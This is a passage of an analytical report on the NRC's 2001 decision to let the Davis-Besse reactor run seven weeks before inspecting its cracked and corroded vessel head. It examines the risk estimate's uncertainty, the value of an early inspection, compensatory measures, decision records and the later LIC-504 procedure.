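The NRC did no uncertainty analysis. Its briefing material gave a range for the increase in core damage frequency (CDF) that spanned a factor of more than 100, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's belief that its results were accurate to within a factor of 2 or 3.

In the Idaho laboratory's model of Davis-Besse, the 95th percentile for CDF from all accidents that start inside the plant is six times the median. Those accidents involve pumps, valves and electrical systems with long operating histories. An estimate for a newly discovered kind of crack is unlikely to be more certain than the laboratory's.

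The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that advises the NRC, discussed the matter at its first full meeting after the discovery of the cavity. According to GAO's consultants, its members repeatedly criticised the staff for not analysing the uncertainty in the nozzle estimate.

An uncertainty analysis would have given managers reason not to put much weight on the difference between 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁵, but it would not have revealed the corrosion. If the NRC had been right about the factor of three, the added probability of core damage from ejected nozzles over the seven weeks would have been between about 2 × 10⁻⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁵. The risk from a corroded head would have added to that, and narrower error bars could have made managers more confident in a figure that left it out.

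### The chance that the argument is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg consider how to treat very small risk estimates, such as the chance that a particle collider will destroy the Earth. They point out that a calculated probability is the probability of disaster given that the argument behind it is sound. Readers also have to consider how likely disaster is if the argument is unsound.

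Let *X* be the accident and *A* the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The analyst's result is P(*X* | *A*), the probability of *X* if the argument *A* is sound. The full formula multiplies this by the probability that *A* is sound, then adds a second term, the probability that *A* is flawed times the probability of *X* in that case. When the analyst's figure is very small, the second term can easily be larger than the first, because experts make mistakes far more often than once in 100,000 arguments.

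For Davis-Besse, P(*X* | *A*) is the NRC's unrounded seven-week figure of 7 × 10⁻⁶. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the model has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong and that the risk of core damage would then be 10⁻³. The total is

7 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.95 + 10⁻³ × 0.05 ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁶ + 5 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵.

The possibility that the model is wrong adds 5 × 10⁻⁵ to the risk, about seven times what the NRC calculated. Halving the calculated figure would lower the total by about 6 per cent, while doing the same to the chance that the model is wrong would lower it by more than 40 per cent. The NRC would therefore have gained more from looking for omissions than from refining the crack growth rates.

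The result depends heavily on the figure of 10⁻³. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and the emergency pumps would work equally well whether or not the break was expected. With the NRC's conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 2.7 × 10⁻³, a core damage risk of 10⁻³ implies a 37 per cent chance of a break within the seven weeks. That is pessimistic, though later burst tests left it unclear how close the lining was to failing. If the chance of a break were 1 per cent, model error would add only about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, a fifth of the calculated risk. Model error makes up more than half of the total risk once the chance of a break exceeds about 5 per cent.

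One of the paper's examples, the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, resembles the Davis-Besse case. The bomb was far more powerful than its designers had predicted because one form of lithium in the fuel, which they had treated as inert, contributed to the explosion. As with the boric acid, the experts knew the material was there but were wrong about what it would do.

### Whether this blocks every decision

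One objection is that anyone can use this formula to reject any estimate. A critic who assumes a 5 per cent chance that the analysis is wrong, and a risk of 10⁻³ if it is, gets a total of at least 5 × 10⁻⁵ whatever the analyst has calculated. Even the exemption the NRC granted in 2022 for an obsolete backup system would look unacceptable, though the relevant accidents had frequencies of about 10⁻¹⁰ per year. The arguments for shutting a reactor down may also be wrong.

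The objection is right that an invented error rate proves nothing, so the critic needs evidence for both added figures. That evidence differs from case to case. In the 2022 case, the operator understood the change it was proposing. At Davis-Besse, a critic could have named the missing mechanism, cited laboratory corrosion rates and pointed to rust inside the containment building. A reviewer who has nothing so specific can still ask how often similar analyses have missed something important, but should be less confident in the resulting figure.

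Defence in depth makes it possible to act without settling on these figures. A barrier that works whatever caused the failure reduces P(*X* | not *A*), even if nobody knows what the model leaves out. The emergency pumps at Davis-Besse would have injected water through the same pipes whether a crack or acid had opened the vessel head.

Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute described a decision of this kind in the transcript of NRC's *34th Regulatory Information Conference (RIC) Technical Session T8* (2022), where he said PRA is "neither omnipotent, nor omniscient". He recalled that after the 2011 Fukushima accident, the industry could have looked for a frequency below which extreme events no longer mattered. But the uncertainty was too great, so it turned to defence in depth and a programme called FLEX, which gave plants portable pumps and generators to use when the installed ones fail.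 True's caution carries some weight because he has worked in PRA for more than forty years and is enthusiastic about it.

He also gave an example of a barrier that would have failed without good analysis. After Fukushima, engineers considered fitting some boiling water reactors with vents to protect the containment in a severe accident. They learned from studying such accidents that the containment would eventually fail even with vents unless operators could also add water. Adding equipment doesn't always add protection, and a risk model can help engineers identify which barriers would work.

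Several NRC staff members told GAO's consultants that the agency's guidelines already allowed for unknown events, including the cavity, because they required defence in depth. The consultants doubted this and thought the staff should have learned from earlier work on reactors that fail to shut down in an emergency. Analysts had calculated in the early 1980s that such failures were very unlikely, but the industry improved the shutdown systems after trouble at Salem 1 in 1983. A later NRC review concluded that the calculations were too uncertain to replace defence in depth.

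The staff's claim was reasonable for the pumps, but it fails for the vessel, which was one of the plant's three barriers. In its December 2002 evaluation, the NRC justified the delay partly by saying that all three barriers had been "intact and reliable". But its staff had told colleagues in November 2001 that one of them was probably degraded, and nobody had looked closely enough to know how badly.

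## Deciding whether the estimate can replace an inspection

In late November 2001, the NRC could either act on its estimate for Davis-Besse or have the nozzles inspected. In Long's view, the agency was using the estimate backwards. He wrote that analysts needed inspection data to improve their models of nozzle cracking, but the NRC was using those models to make the need for the data "appear to be less urgent", which made the burden of a prompt inspection harder to justify.

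How valuable an inspection seems depends on how dangerous the damage seems. If a model underestimates the danger by classing a badly cracked plant as average, it also makes the inspection that would reveal the mistake seem less valuable than it is.

### What an early inspection is worth

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a result you can expect if you learn the facts before choosing than if you choose now. If you would make the same choice whatever you learned, the information is worth nothing. An inspection is worth paying for if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost.

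At Davis-Besse the choice was between inspecting by 31 December and inspecting on 16 February, so only losses during those 47 days are relevant to the decision. The closest published shutdown costs are from the outage that began that February. *Financial Impact of Nuclear Power Plants* (Allen, Simko and Cross, 2009) reports that FirstEnergy at first expected the outage to last two to three months and cost $15 million to $30 million.

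In the table below, an extra shutdown in December costs $15 million. The other costs are invented for illustration. A break in the vessel head costs $1 billion if the emergency systems prevent core damage and $100 billion if they fail. With the NRC's conditional core damage probability (CCDP) of 2.7 × 10⁻³, the average loss from a break is about $1.27 billion.

The plant is either as the NRC estimated, with a 0.26 per cent chance of a break during the 47 days, or much worse, with a 10 per cent chance (also invented). The inspection finds any dangerous damage, and the plant stays shut until workers have repaired it.

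| Expected loss | Plant is as the NRC estimated | Plant is much worse |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect by 31 December | $15 million | $15 million |
| Wait until 16 February | $3.3 million | $127 million |

Waiting is the better choice in the first column and a very bad one in the second. If *q* is the probability that the plant is much worse than estimated, the two options cost the same when

3.3 + *q* × (127 − 3.3) = 15, which gives *q* ≈ 0.095.

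With these inputs, the NRC should insist on the early inspection if it thinks the probability *q* that the plant is much worse than estimated is more than about one in ten. The risk estimate supplies the first column but not *q*. A manager who relies on the estimate alone treats *q* as zero, which is the mistake Long had in mind.

The threshold depends heavily on the costs. AP's *The company expects to have the crippled plant ready for restart* puts Davis-Besse's costs for the last quarter of 2002 at $97 million, including operations, maintenance and replacement energy. At that rate, a reactor that stood idle for six weeks waiting for inspection equipment would cost about $45 million, and the threshold would rise to about one in three. The $45 million probably overstates the cost of the delay, since a running plant also pays for operations and maintenance.

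The threshold also depends on which losses the analyst counts. An analyst who counts only core damage leaves out the $1 billion loss from a break that the emergency systems handle. This raises the threshold from under 10 per cent to 54 per cent, even though the nozzles are just as likely to fail.

Cheap information can be worth a lot when the choice is this close. If *q* is 10 per cent, inspecting early costs $15 million and waiting costs slightly more on average. Someone who knew the plant's condition would shut it down early only if it was much worse than estimated. Their average loss would be about $4.4 million, so knowing the condition in advance is worth more than $10 million. The photographs of rust on the vessel head would not have settled the matter, but asking the resident inspector what he had seen would have cost almost nothing.

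### Weighing the six sister plants

The obvious place to look for evidence about *q* was the six other Babcock and Wilcox reactors, all of which had leaked. The figure of seven in eight for a leak at Davis-Besse comes from Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of predicting the next case from a short run of similar ones. Let θ be the proportion of such plants that leak, and suppose that at the outset every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The probability of six leaks in six plants is θ⁶, so after seeing them the analyst weights each value of θ by θ⁶. The average value of θ is then

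∫ θ × θ⁶ dθ ÷ ∫ θ⁶ dθ = (1/8) ÷ (1/7) = 7/8,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. In general, if *s* of *n* plants have a problem, the rule gives (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) for the next one.

With only six plants, the starting assumption matters. A sceptic who had expected one plant in ten to leak, as firmly as if that figure came from ten earlier plants, would get (1 + 6)/(10 + 6), or 44 per cent, which is still high for a condition the plant's licence prohibited. The rule also treats Davis-Besse as interchangeable with the other six. If its hotter vessel head made it more prone to cracking, seven in eight is too low.

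The same rule applies to more serious damage. Three of the six plants had circumferential cracks, so the rule gives a 4/8 chance that Davis-Besse had them too. At one of the three, Oconee 3, the cracks were about half the size needed to eject a nozzle, so the rule gives a 2/8 chance that Davis-Besse had damage at least that bad.

| Question about Davis-Besse | Chance | What the figure rests on |
|---|---|---|
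| Is a nozzle leaking? | 7 in 8 | Six of six sister plants |
| Does a nozzle have a circumferential crack? | 1 in 2 | Three of six |
| Are there cracks as large as Oconee 3's? | 1 in 4 | One of six |
| Will a nozzle be ejected in the seven weeks? | 1 in 390 | The NRC's adjusted crack model |
| Will the core be damaged in the seven weeks? | 1 in 140,000 | The crack model and the CCDP |

These figures can all be right at once. The chance of a leak is about 125,000 times the chance of core damage, because a leak is about 340 times as likely as an ejection, and an ejection is about 370 times as likely as core damage. The second ratio depends on the emergency pumps and their operators, so a manager can't use it to judge the condition of the nozzles. Someone who hears only "one in 140,000" could easily conclude that an inspection would find nothing, when it would probably find a leak and would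 have an even chance of finding the kind of crack that prompted the NRC's bulletin.

The value of *q* is lower than the one in four chance of damage like Oconee 3's, perhaps much lower, because cracks of that size still had to double before they ejected a nozzle. But the NRC didn't know enough to put *q* clearly below one in ten, so with the costs in the table the decision was close.

### Whether seven weeks mattered

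Meserve answered that the inspection would happen in any case, "by order or by agreement". A year after the decision, the NRC added in its written evaluation that the cracks would not grow appreciably in seven weeks.

He is right that postponing an inspection is much less serious than cancelling it. The delay adds only the risk of what might go wrong in those 47 days, so the table counts nothing else. Even corrosion, which the NRC had left out of its model, would have removed only about half an inch of steel in that time, at a rate of four inches a year.

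The argument from slow growth is weaker, because it is reassuring only if the damage was already small. A nozzle almost severed in December could have failed in January with little further cracking. The NRC was relying on the size of the cracks found at other plants, without the inspection that would have measured those at Davis-Besse.

An inspection in December would probably also have alerted other operators seven weeks sooner to the danger of a corroded head. GAO reports that after the discovery the NRC required operators to examine their vessel heads more extensively. FirstEnergy had little reason to count the benefit of an earlier warning when it asked for more time, but the NRC did, because it was responsible for 69 such reactors. Counting that benefit makes the case for inspecting early somewhat stronger than the table suggests.

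### How people respond to near misses

None of the sixteen leaking nozzles at the sister plants had been ejected. This is fair evidence that leaks seldom lead to ejections, but it may also make people feel safer than it justifies.

Dillon and Tinsley studied this effect in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), looking at events where chance helped prevent a failure. In their first study, students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. The manager's ratings were about as good after a near miss as after a success, but differed significantly after a failure.

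In later experiments, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. In one of these, Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but only one group read a paragraph about earlier near misses. Across the experiments, people with near-miss information saw less risk and were more likely to choose the riskier option. They had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure, so a person can apparently accept a risk figure and still feel safer than the figure warrants.

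Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found a similar effect with flood insurance. People with information about near misses were less likely to buy it, even if they had a particular interest in risk. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios that included a hurricane and an oil rig in the path of a storm. They found that near misses often reassure people but can also prompt them to act, depending on how they interpret the near miss.

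Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed too. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a 1998 study of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. The first struck North Carolina instead, but the researchers found no sign that this "false alarm" made people less willing to evacuate for the second. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, cites earlier research in which some farmers became more cautious after a near miss and others became less so.

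Leadership may affect whether people recognise near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes an analysis of two decades of anomalies on NASA's unmanned missions, which found that people were more likely to do so when leaders stressed the project's importance and put safety ahead of goals such as efficiency.

There is much less evidence that a calculated risk makes people discount warning signs. The experiments varied what participants knew about near misses but did not test whether seeing a risk figure has the same effect. The evidence from Davis-Besse is mainly what NRC officials later said about their own reasoning, and their accounts differed. One told GAO that he had wanted the shutdown order because the data were too weak to show that an ejection was unlikely enough. Others said they had accepted the February date largely because of the risk estimate.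 Another said he had ignored the estimate but thought many of his colleagues had relied on it.

GAO's consultants believed that the estimate had played an important part, but that probably nobody would ever know how much. The officials were also explaining a controversial decision at least a year after making it. Long's complaint about how the NRC *used* the models doesn't depend on whether the figure made anyone feel safer, because the reasoning is circular either way.

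### When an estimate can justify waiting

Long's objection to replacing inspections with generic risk assessments doesn't rule out using an estimate to decide *when* to inspect. An estimate can reasonably justify a delay if:

- waiting is still the better choice when the analyst allows for a plant much worse than average, and counts the cost of a break as well as core damage;
- the estimate includes evidence about the condition of this particular plant, so that it doesn't simply assume what the inspection is meant to check;
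- someone has already looked at the cheaper evidence, such as maintenance records, photographs and the observations of people who work there;
- the damage started from a known size and grows slowly, or operators can detect it getting worse in time to shut down.

Davis-Besse did not clearly meet the first condition and failed the other three. FirstEnergy had no recent examination of all its nozzles, the NRC's analysts had apparently not spoken to the resident inspector, and nobody could measure a crack while the reactor was running.

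The shorter delay at D.C. Cook had a better basis. Because the reactor had been idle for a month, its nozzles would have spent no more time at operating temperature by mid-January than if it had run without a break until the end of December. This evidence was specific to that reactor and showed that any cracks would have no longer to grow than under uninterrupted operation to the end of December, although it did not show that the nozzles were sound.

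Long thought that if an estimate did not meet these conditions, the NRC should fall back on the ordinary engineering rules it had developed before risk assessment was available. The agency did something similar after workers found the cavity. It responded without waiting for a better estimate, even though it did not know the risk well enough to give the damage a colour on its scale of safety significance.

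## Setting conditions on continued operation and recording the decision

A regulator that lets a damaged plant keep running can ask the operator to take compensatory measures, which are temporary steps to reduce the risk. A measure should count in the risk argument only if the operator can explain how it lowers the risk, an analyst has calculated by how much, and someone has checked that it is in place. FirstEnergy offered several measures in late November 2001, but GAO found no in-depth or formal analysis of how they would affect safety at Davis-Besse.

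### What FirstEnergy's offers were worth

FirstEnergy's three main offers each affected a different part of the NRC's seven-week estimate: the ejection frequency, the conditional core damage probability (CCDP) and the length of the period. The NRC apparently didn't record a separate risk reduction for any of them, but the figures it had allow a rough calculation.

FirstEnergy proposed to lower the coolant temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit. The mechanism was sound, because nozzle cracks grow more slowly in cooler metal. Engineers often assume that the growth rate is proportional to e^(−Q/RT), where *T* is the absolute temperature, *R* is the gas constant and *Q* measures how sensitive the process is to heat. If *Q* is 130 kilojoules per mole, a typical value for alloy 600, the new growth rate as a fraction of the old one is

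exp[−(130,000 ÷ 8.314) × (1/587.6 − 1/591.5)] ≈ 0.84.

At the lower temperature, the cracks would grow about as much in 47 days as they would have in 39 days at the old temperature. One NRC official told GAO that so small a drop over seven weeks would have little effect on crack growth, and called the measures "window dressing". The NRC later defended the delay by arguing that the cracks would hardly grow in seven weeks anyway, but if that was true, the temperature cut was even less useful because there was almost no growth to slow down.

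The second offer was to assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle was ejected. NRC staff thought this would reduce the risk significantly. In the Idaho laboratory's model, the risk would fall by 40 per cent if the operator never made an error in the later switch to recirculated water. But GAO describes the new operator's job as turning on safety equipment by hand. If the job didn't include that switch, the reduction would have been much smaller.

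The table credits both measures generously by assuming that the frequency of ejections falls in proportion to the reduction in crack growth and that the operator eliminates the modelled error.

| Measures in place | Added probability of core damage over seven weeks |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Cooler coolant | 5.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Assigned operator | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Both | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

Halving the risk would have been worthwhile, but the halved risk would still have been seven times the limit of 5 × 10⁻⁷ that Regulatory Guide 1.177 sets for temporary conditions.

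The third offer, to move the shutdown from 31 March to 16 February, had the clearest effect because it removed 43 days of operation and nearly halved the added probability of core damage. But that reduction is only relative to FirstEnergy's original request, and the new date did not make the 47 days of operation after the NRC's deadline any safer.

### An operator with other duties

After approving the delay, the NRC learned that FirstEnergy had never planned to dedicate an operator to this task, which would be added to someone's regular duties. The measure still had some value because that person would have known the job was theirs. But an operator busy with other work might respond late or not at all, so the NRC could no longer assume the benefit of a dedicated operator.

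The NRC could also have checked this condition easily. Its resident inspectors worked at the plant and could have asked to see the shift roster and the operator's written instructions before the agency accepted the offer. By March 2004 the NRC had revised its guidance to make operators more likely to carry out such commitments.

### A show of hands

The vote on 28 November, in which three people wanted to go ahead with the shutdown order, is less informative than it seems. Long, one of the three, recalls that managers substantially outnumbered technical reviewers in the room, although reviewers outnumber managers in the office as a whole. He took the show of hands as a quick way to see where each person stood, and expected the managers to decide by weighing the reasons everyone had given in earlier discussions.

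A count of hands records none of those reasons. It can also leave unclear what people agreed to. The vote on the second question was unanimous, but Long and the Inspector General later interpreted the question differently. A one-sentence record of the question, written that day in the associate director's words, would probably have prevented the disagreement.

When the NRC decided to let Davis-Besse run past December, its guidance already required staff to document all important meetings and to record the data, methods and reasons behind decisions, including oral ones, in enough detail for "proper scrutiny" by outside agencies. GAO found no record of the meeting at which the NRC made this decision. An NRC official said that once the agency had dropped the order, the staff needed to discuss how their view of the five safety principles had changed, but GAO found no evidence that they did.

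### A written basis a year later

When the NRC accepted the February date in December 2001, it told FirstEnergy that its assessment would follow soon. The NRC issued the assessment on 3 December 2002, nine months after workers found the cavity.

In September 2001 the staff judged that Davis-Besse met one of the five principles and failed four. According to the NRC's reply to GAO, the assessment of December 2002 found that the plant had met four. It found sufficient safety margin, for example, because even the largest circumferential cracks found at any plant were well short of causing a failure. The NRC considered the fifth principle, monitoring, irrelevant to a decision that lasted only six weeks. Any of these judgements might be defensible, but the record doesn't show who changed their mind, when, or on what evidence. An explanation written after the outcome is known can't establish what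 the managers believed beforehand.

The NRC accepted part of this criticism. Its lessons-learned task force recommended changing the guidance so that staff would adequately document such decisions. In May 2004, the agency told GAO that it agreed with many of the draft report's findings, but it insisted that its risk estimate had been within the guidelines and suggested that the "confusion" might come from its method for short-term risks.

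That claim is hard to test without a record of which figure the managers saw and what they compared it with. According to Long, his division director had recommended the process to the commissioners as "a good and appropriate model for future actions", but other staff could hardly follow it in later cases because nobody had written it down.

### LIC-504

The NRC rejected GAO's recommendation to write specific guidance for shutdown decisions, but in October 2005 it issued LIC-504 for trial use as its procedure for newly discovered safety problems. In the 2020 edition, the NRC says that LIC-504 and a companion procedure on safety orders address GAO's recommendations.

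The staff first ask whether the problem requires immediate action. If it does, they leave LIC-504 and use the procedure for issuing orders. If it doesn't, they ask whether the problem is clearly of very low significance, in which case they record why and stop. For everything in between, there are seven steps:

1. describe the problem and what it does to the plant;
2. define the options;
3. assess each option, mainly against the five principles;
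4. combine the results into a recommendation and decide what to monitor;
5. brief the person who will make the decision;
6. document the decision and the reasons for it;
7. tell the people it affects.

The staff have a month to document whether immediate action is needed, but they must tell managers about an urgent danger as soon as they can. The full process should take three months to a year, depending on how much detail the problem needs.

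GAO had also asked the NRC to say how much weight each factor should carry. The agency replied in LIC-504 that the factors differ too much to be combined by a formal method, so the procedure focuses on showing each one clearly. It expressly gives no guidance on how managers should decide. If a plant complies with the regulations, the burden of proof is still on the NRC's staff to show that compliance is not enough to protect the public.

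### The numerical triggers

Staff should consider prompt action if the plant's core damage frequency (CDF), including the effect of the problem, is around 1 × 10⁻³ per year or higher, or if its large early release frequency (LERF) is around 1 × 10⁻⁴ per year or higher. A problem can count as having very low significance if it adds less than 1 × 10⁻⁶ per year to CDF and less than 1 × 10⁻⁷ per year to LERF, and barely affects defence in depth or safety margins.

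With the NRC's estimate for the cracks, Davis-Besse's CDF was at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ per year, roughly an eighth of the upper trigger of 1 × 10⁻³. Using the NRC's CCDP, nozzle ejections would have had to occur about once every three years for the CDF to reach that trigger. Long's objection to a limit on core damage therefore applies to this trigger as well.

Apart from the numbers, staff should also consider acting if several barriers are moderately to significantly degraded, or if a small further change could cause a sudden failure. In November 2001 the NRC's staff thought one barrier was probably degraded and didn't know how close it was to failing. LIC-504 would have given them grounds to argue for an order but not required one.

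A less prominent passage covers cases like Davis-Besse, where an active process is damaging the pressure boundary. The NRC now says that calculating an increased frequency of loss-of-coolant accidents in such cases "would not make sense", and suggests calculating the probability of such an accident during the period in question. It also warns that the limits in Regulatory Guides 1.174 and 1.177 may not apply. On the NRC's own figures, the probability of a loss-of-coolant accident at Davis-Besse was about 1 in 390 over the seven weeks. The agency has set no limit for this measure, so a manager would still have to decide whether 1 in 390 was acceptable, but would at least be judging the probability of the accident that the inspection was meant to prevent.

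### Uncertainty, temporary measures and dissent

Franovich explains in *Making Effective Decisions in Using Defense in Depth, Safety Margins, and Risk!* that LIC-504 teams are supposed to make conservative assumptions when information is missing. They also test how much the result changes under other assumptions, and tell managers promptly if new information could change it. For damage to parts such as a vessel head, a detailed review must cover the quality of the crack model and the inspection data.

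The advice is weaker on failures missing from the model. The NRC suggests matching the affected equipment to something already in the model, which works only if the analysts know what the problem affects. It relies on monitoring to catch the rest, but monitoring would not have worked for the nozzles at Davis-Besse.

LIC-504 allows compensatory measures that would be unacceptable as permanent arrangements. The team should describe how the risk assessment accounts for these measures and how uncertain their effect is. Monitoring should then confirm that the chosen action is working, using clear criteria and something staff can measure. These steps would have filled most of the gaps in the review of FirstEnergy's offers.

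Analysts who disagree first try to reach a consensus. If they can't, the dissenters may let the team go ahead, and the team sends their opinion to the decision-maker with the recommendation. The team can also do more analysis or ask management to settle the matter, and any dissenter can use the NRC's formal process for refusing to concur. A manager who rejects the team's recommendation should explain why in some detail. These procedures are better than a simple vote, but the NRC describes its forms and report formats as guidance, so the quality of the record still depends on the people involved.

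### High-energy electrical faults, 2021–22

A high-energy arcing fault is an electrical short circuit violent enough to cause an explosion and start a fire. In 2001, one at the Maanshan plant in Taiwan disabled an emergency power supply, and when a backup generator failed independently, the plant lost all alternating-current power for about two hours. Later tests suggested that risk models might misjudge how far the damage from such faults spreads. In 2021, the NRC opened a LIC-504 review, which Weerakkody describes in *Using An Integrated Risk-Informed Decision-Making Process to Address High Energy Arcing Fault*.

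The team walked through two volunteer plants and compared the old and new methods of modelling these faults. At the first plant, the new method lowered the estimated CDF from arcing faults from 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, largely because it gave credit for fire barriers around cables and for how quickly the plant cut off a fault. At the second, it raised the estimate from 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year because it predicted wider damage from faults in the enclosed conductors that carry power around the plant.

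The team also made a rough estimate for the whole industry. It counted six significant arcing faults in about 1,200 reactor-years since 2010, and multiplied by a CCDP chosen to be high:

6/1,200 × 1 × 10⁻³ = 5 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year.

Unlike in FirstEnergy's leak calculation, the analysts here knew how long the reactors had been running. They also left out the earlier years, which had fewer recorded events and would have lowered the result.

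The team concluded that the overall risk had not risen enough to justify new requirements. It recommended that the NRC send operators an information notice and share the review's findings, including that a handful of scenarios accounted for much of the risk. This was reasonable for the industry as a whole but is harder to justify for the second plant, whose estimate was about seven times the industry figure and reflected an increase more than three times the limit for a licence change. Weerakkody notes that that plant's analysis was simplified and deliberately pessimistic, and that the risk varies greatly between plants.

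He considers the process a success, but he is not neutral, since the NRC lists him as LIC-504's main contact. The review still shows that the staff could set out their figures, assumptions and recommendations for outsiders to check. It was an easier test of the process than Davis-Besse, because the team could visit the equipment while the plants were running and no shutdown date was approaching.

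LIC-504's standing in October 2026 is uncertain. The edition that took effect on 9 March 2020 has a certification date of 9 March 2025, and the NRC may have renewed, revised or withdrawn the procedure. Anyone who intends to rely on it should first ask the agency which edition is in force.

### What a decision record should contain

The NRC asks for several of the items below in LIC-504, and the others would have settled disputes about Davis-Besse. The decision-maker should sign the record before the extra period of operation begins. It should include:

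- the exact question the decision-maker answered, the options they rejected, and the date on which the permission ends;
- the risk estimate with its units, the period it covers, the limit it was compared with, and who supplied the inputs;
- the assumptions that could change the answer, and the kinds of failure that the model leaves out;
- each compensatory measure, with how it works, how much it reduces the risk, and who checked that it was in place;
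- what the operator will monitor, and which findings would end the permission early;
- the decision-maker's reasons, especially where they depart from the staff's advice;
- each dissenter's reasons in their own words, with a reply.

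## Checking the estimate once the inspection is done

Davis-Besse ran from 31 December 2001 to 16 February 2002 without ejecting a nozzle, as the NRC had expected. This is very weak evidence that the estimate was right, because a plant at much higher risk would probably also have run for those seven weeks without an ejection.

Suppose the NRC had thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the plant was much worse than estimated. As in the earlier cost comparison, the chance of a break in the 47 days is 0.26 per cent if the estimate is right and 10 per cent if the plant is much worse. After 47 days without a break, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the plant is much worse as

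0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.9974) ≈ 0.09.

The probability that the estimate was unsound has fallen only from 10 per cent to 9. If a nozzle had been ejected, the same calculation would have raised it to about 81 per cent, leaving a 19 per cent chance that the estimate was sound and the ejection was bad luck.

After an inspection, a reviewer can better test the estimate by comparing the analysts' assumptions about the nozzles with what inspectors found, and by comparing the estimate with a later one for the same kind of accident over the same period.

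### What the inspection confirmed and contradicted

FirstEnergy removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the vessel head before it could examine the metal properly. NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) reports a second, much smaller cavity beside another leaking nozzle. It also gives the company's conclusion that the nozzle beside the main cavity had probably been leaking for six to eight years.

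| Expectation before the inspection | What inspectors found |
|---|---|
| A 7 in 8 chance of a leak, from the sister plants | Three leaking nozzles |
| Between one and nine leaking nozzles (FirstEnergy) | Three |
| A 1 in 2 chance of a circumferential crack, from the sister plants | One, and it was small |
| A 1 in 4 chance of cracks as large as Oconee 3's, from the sister plants | None that large |
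| No circumferential cracks in the four central nozzles (FirstEnergy) | The only circumferential crack was in one of these four |
| A 5 per cent chance that an inspection misses a leak (FirstEnergy) | A leak that had probably gone unnoticed for six to eight years |
| Leaking acid dries without harming the head (NRC) | Cavities beside two nozzles |

The size and type of the cracks were within the range the NRC staff had predicted, as chairman Meserve wrote, and GAO agreed that their number and extent matched the staff's analyses. Meserve took this to mean that the inspection "served to validate" the staff's conclusion that an ejection was acceptably unlikely. But the staff had expected leaks and some circumferential cracking whether the chance of an ejection was one in 390 or several times higher, so finding them does little to confirm the lower figure.

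The failed assumptions are more informative. FirstEnergy had assumed that circumferential cracking was impossible in the four central nozzles, and one such crack is enough to refute that. All three leaks were also in those four nozzles. If each of the 69 nozzles had been equally likely to leak, the chance of that would have been about one in 13,000.

FirstEnergy's estimate that an inspection had a 5 per cent chance of missing a leak also looks far too low. At that rate, the chance of missing the same leak in both 1998 and 2000 would be 1 in 400. FirstEnergy had applied the figure only to the other nozzles, but the NRC's decision to give inspections no credit is still much better supported.

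### A later estimate for the same accident

By early 2003, some people were defending the original estimate by pointing out that the risk of nozzle ejection, recalculated after the inspection, was only about twice as high. Long thought this comparison had "an apples-to-oranges quality". The later calculation took into account that two nozzles had leaked for long enough to create cavities. The earlier one covered 65 nozzles and left out the ones that turned out to be damaged.

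His objection is a strong criticism of the model, but leaving out the central nozzles barely changed the total, so the figure for the whole plant could be about right even though the model predicted the leaks in the wrong place.

In the 2005 analysis, the NRC halved its 2001 estimate of the ejection frequency, to about 1 × 10⁻² per year. For six weeks of operation, it estimated the added probability of core damage from nozzle ejection alone at 6 × 10⁻⁶, with a range of 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶. The original rate gives 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ for the same six weeks.

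This agreement is partly a coincidence, because two changes almost cancel out. The ejection frequency halved, but the implied chance of an ejection leading to core damage rose from one in 370 to about one in 200. The risk in the NRC's low, middle and high cases also doesn't rise in proportion to the ejection frequency, so some of it may come from something other than ejections.

Still, the original estimate did well on ejection frequency, which it was designed to predict. The new frequencies came from models the NRC had developed with Argonne, the laboratory whose unfinished results it had set aside in 2001. These frequencies ranged from 2.1 × 10⁻³ to 1.6 × 10⁻² per year. The NRC's original figure of 2.0 × 10⁻² is slightly above that range, and FirstEnergy's 2.58 × 10⁻³ is near the bottom of it.

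### Six in a thousand

The best-known retrospective figure is much higher. In September 2004, the NRC announced that the problems at Davis-Besse had carried a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage during the year before workers found the cavity (NRC, 2004). This figure and the original estimate of 7.0 × 10⁻⁶ cover different periods and different faults, so the ratio between them, about 860, is a misleading measure of the NRC's error.

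The figure of 6 × 10⁻³ is for a full year and includes two faults discovered months after the shutdown. After a break, the emergency pumps eventually have to recirculate water that collects in a pit called the sump. Loose paint and other debris in the containment building could have blocked the screen over the sump, and debris in the water could have wrecked the high-pressure pumps.

The NRC normally rates each fault separately in its significance determination process, which uses colours to rate inspection findings. It rated the damaged head red, the sump yellow and the pumps white. Assuming the emergency systems worked normally, its best estimate for the head alone was 6 × 10⁻⁴ over the year, with a range of 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³. The sump and pump faults each added only a few in a million if breaks were as rare as usual.

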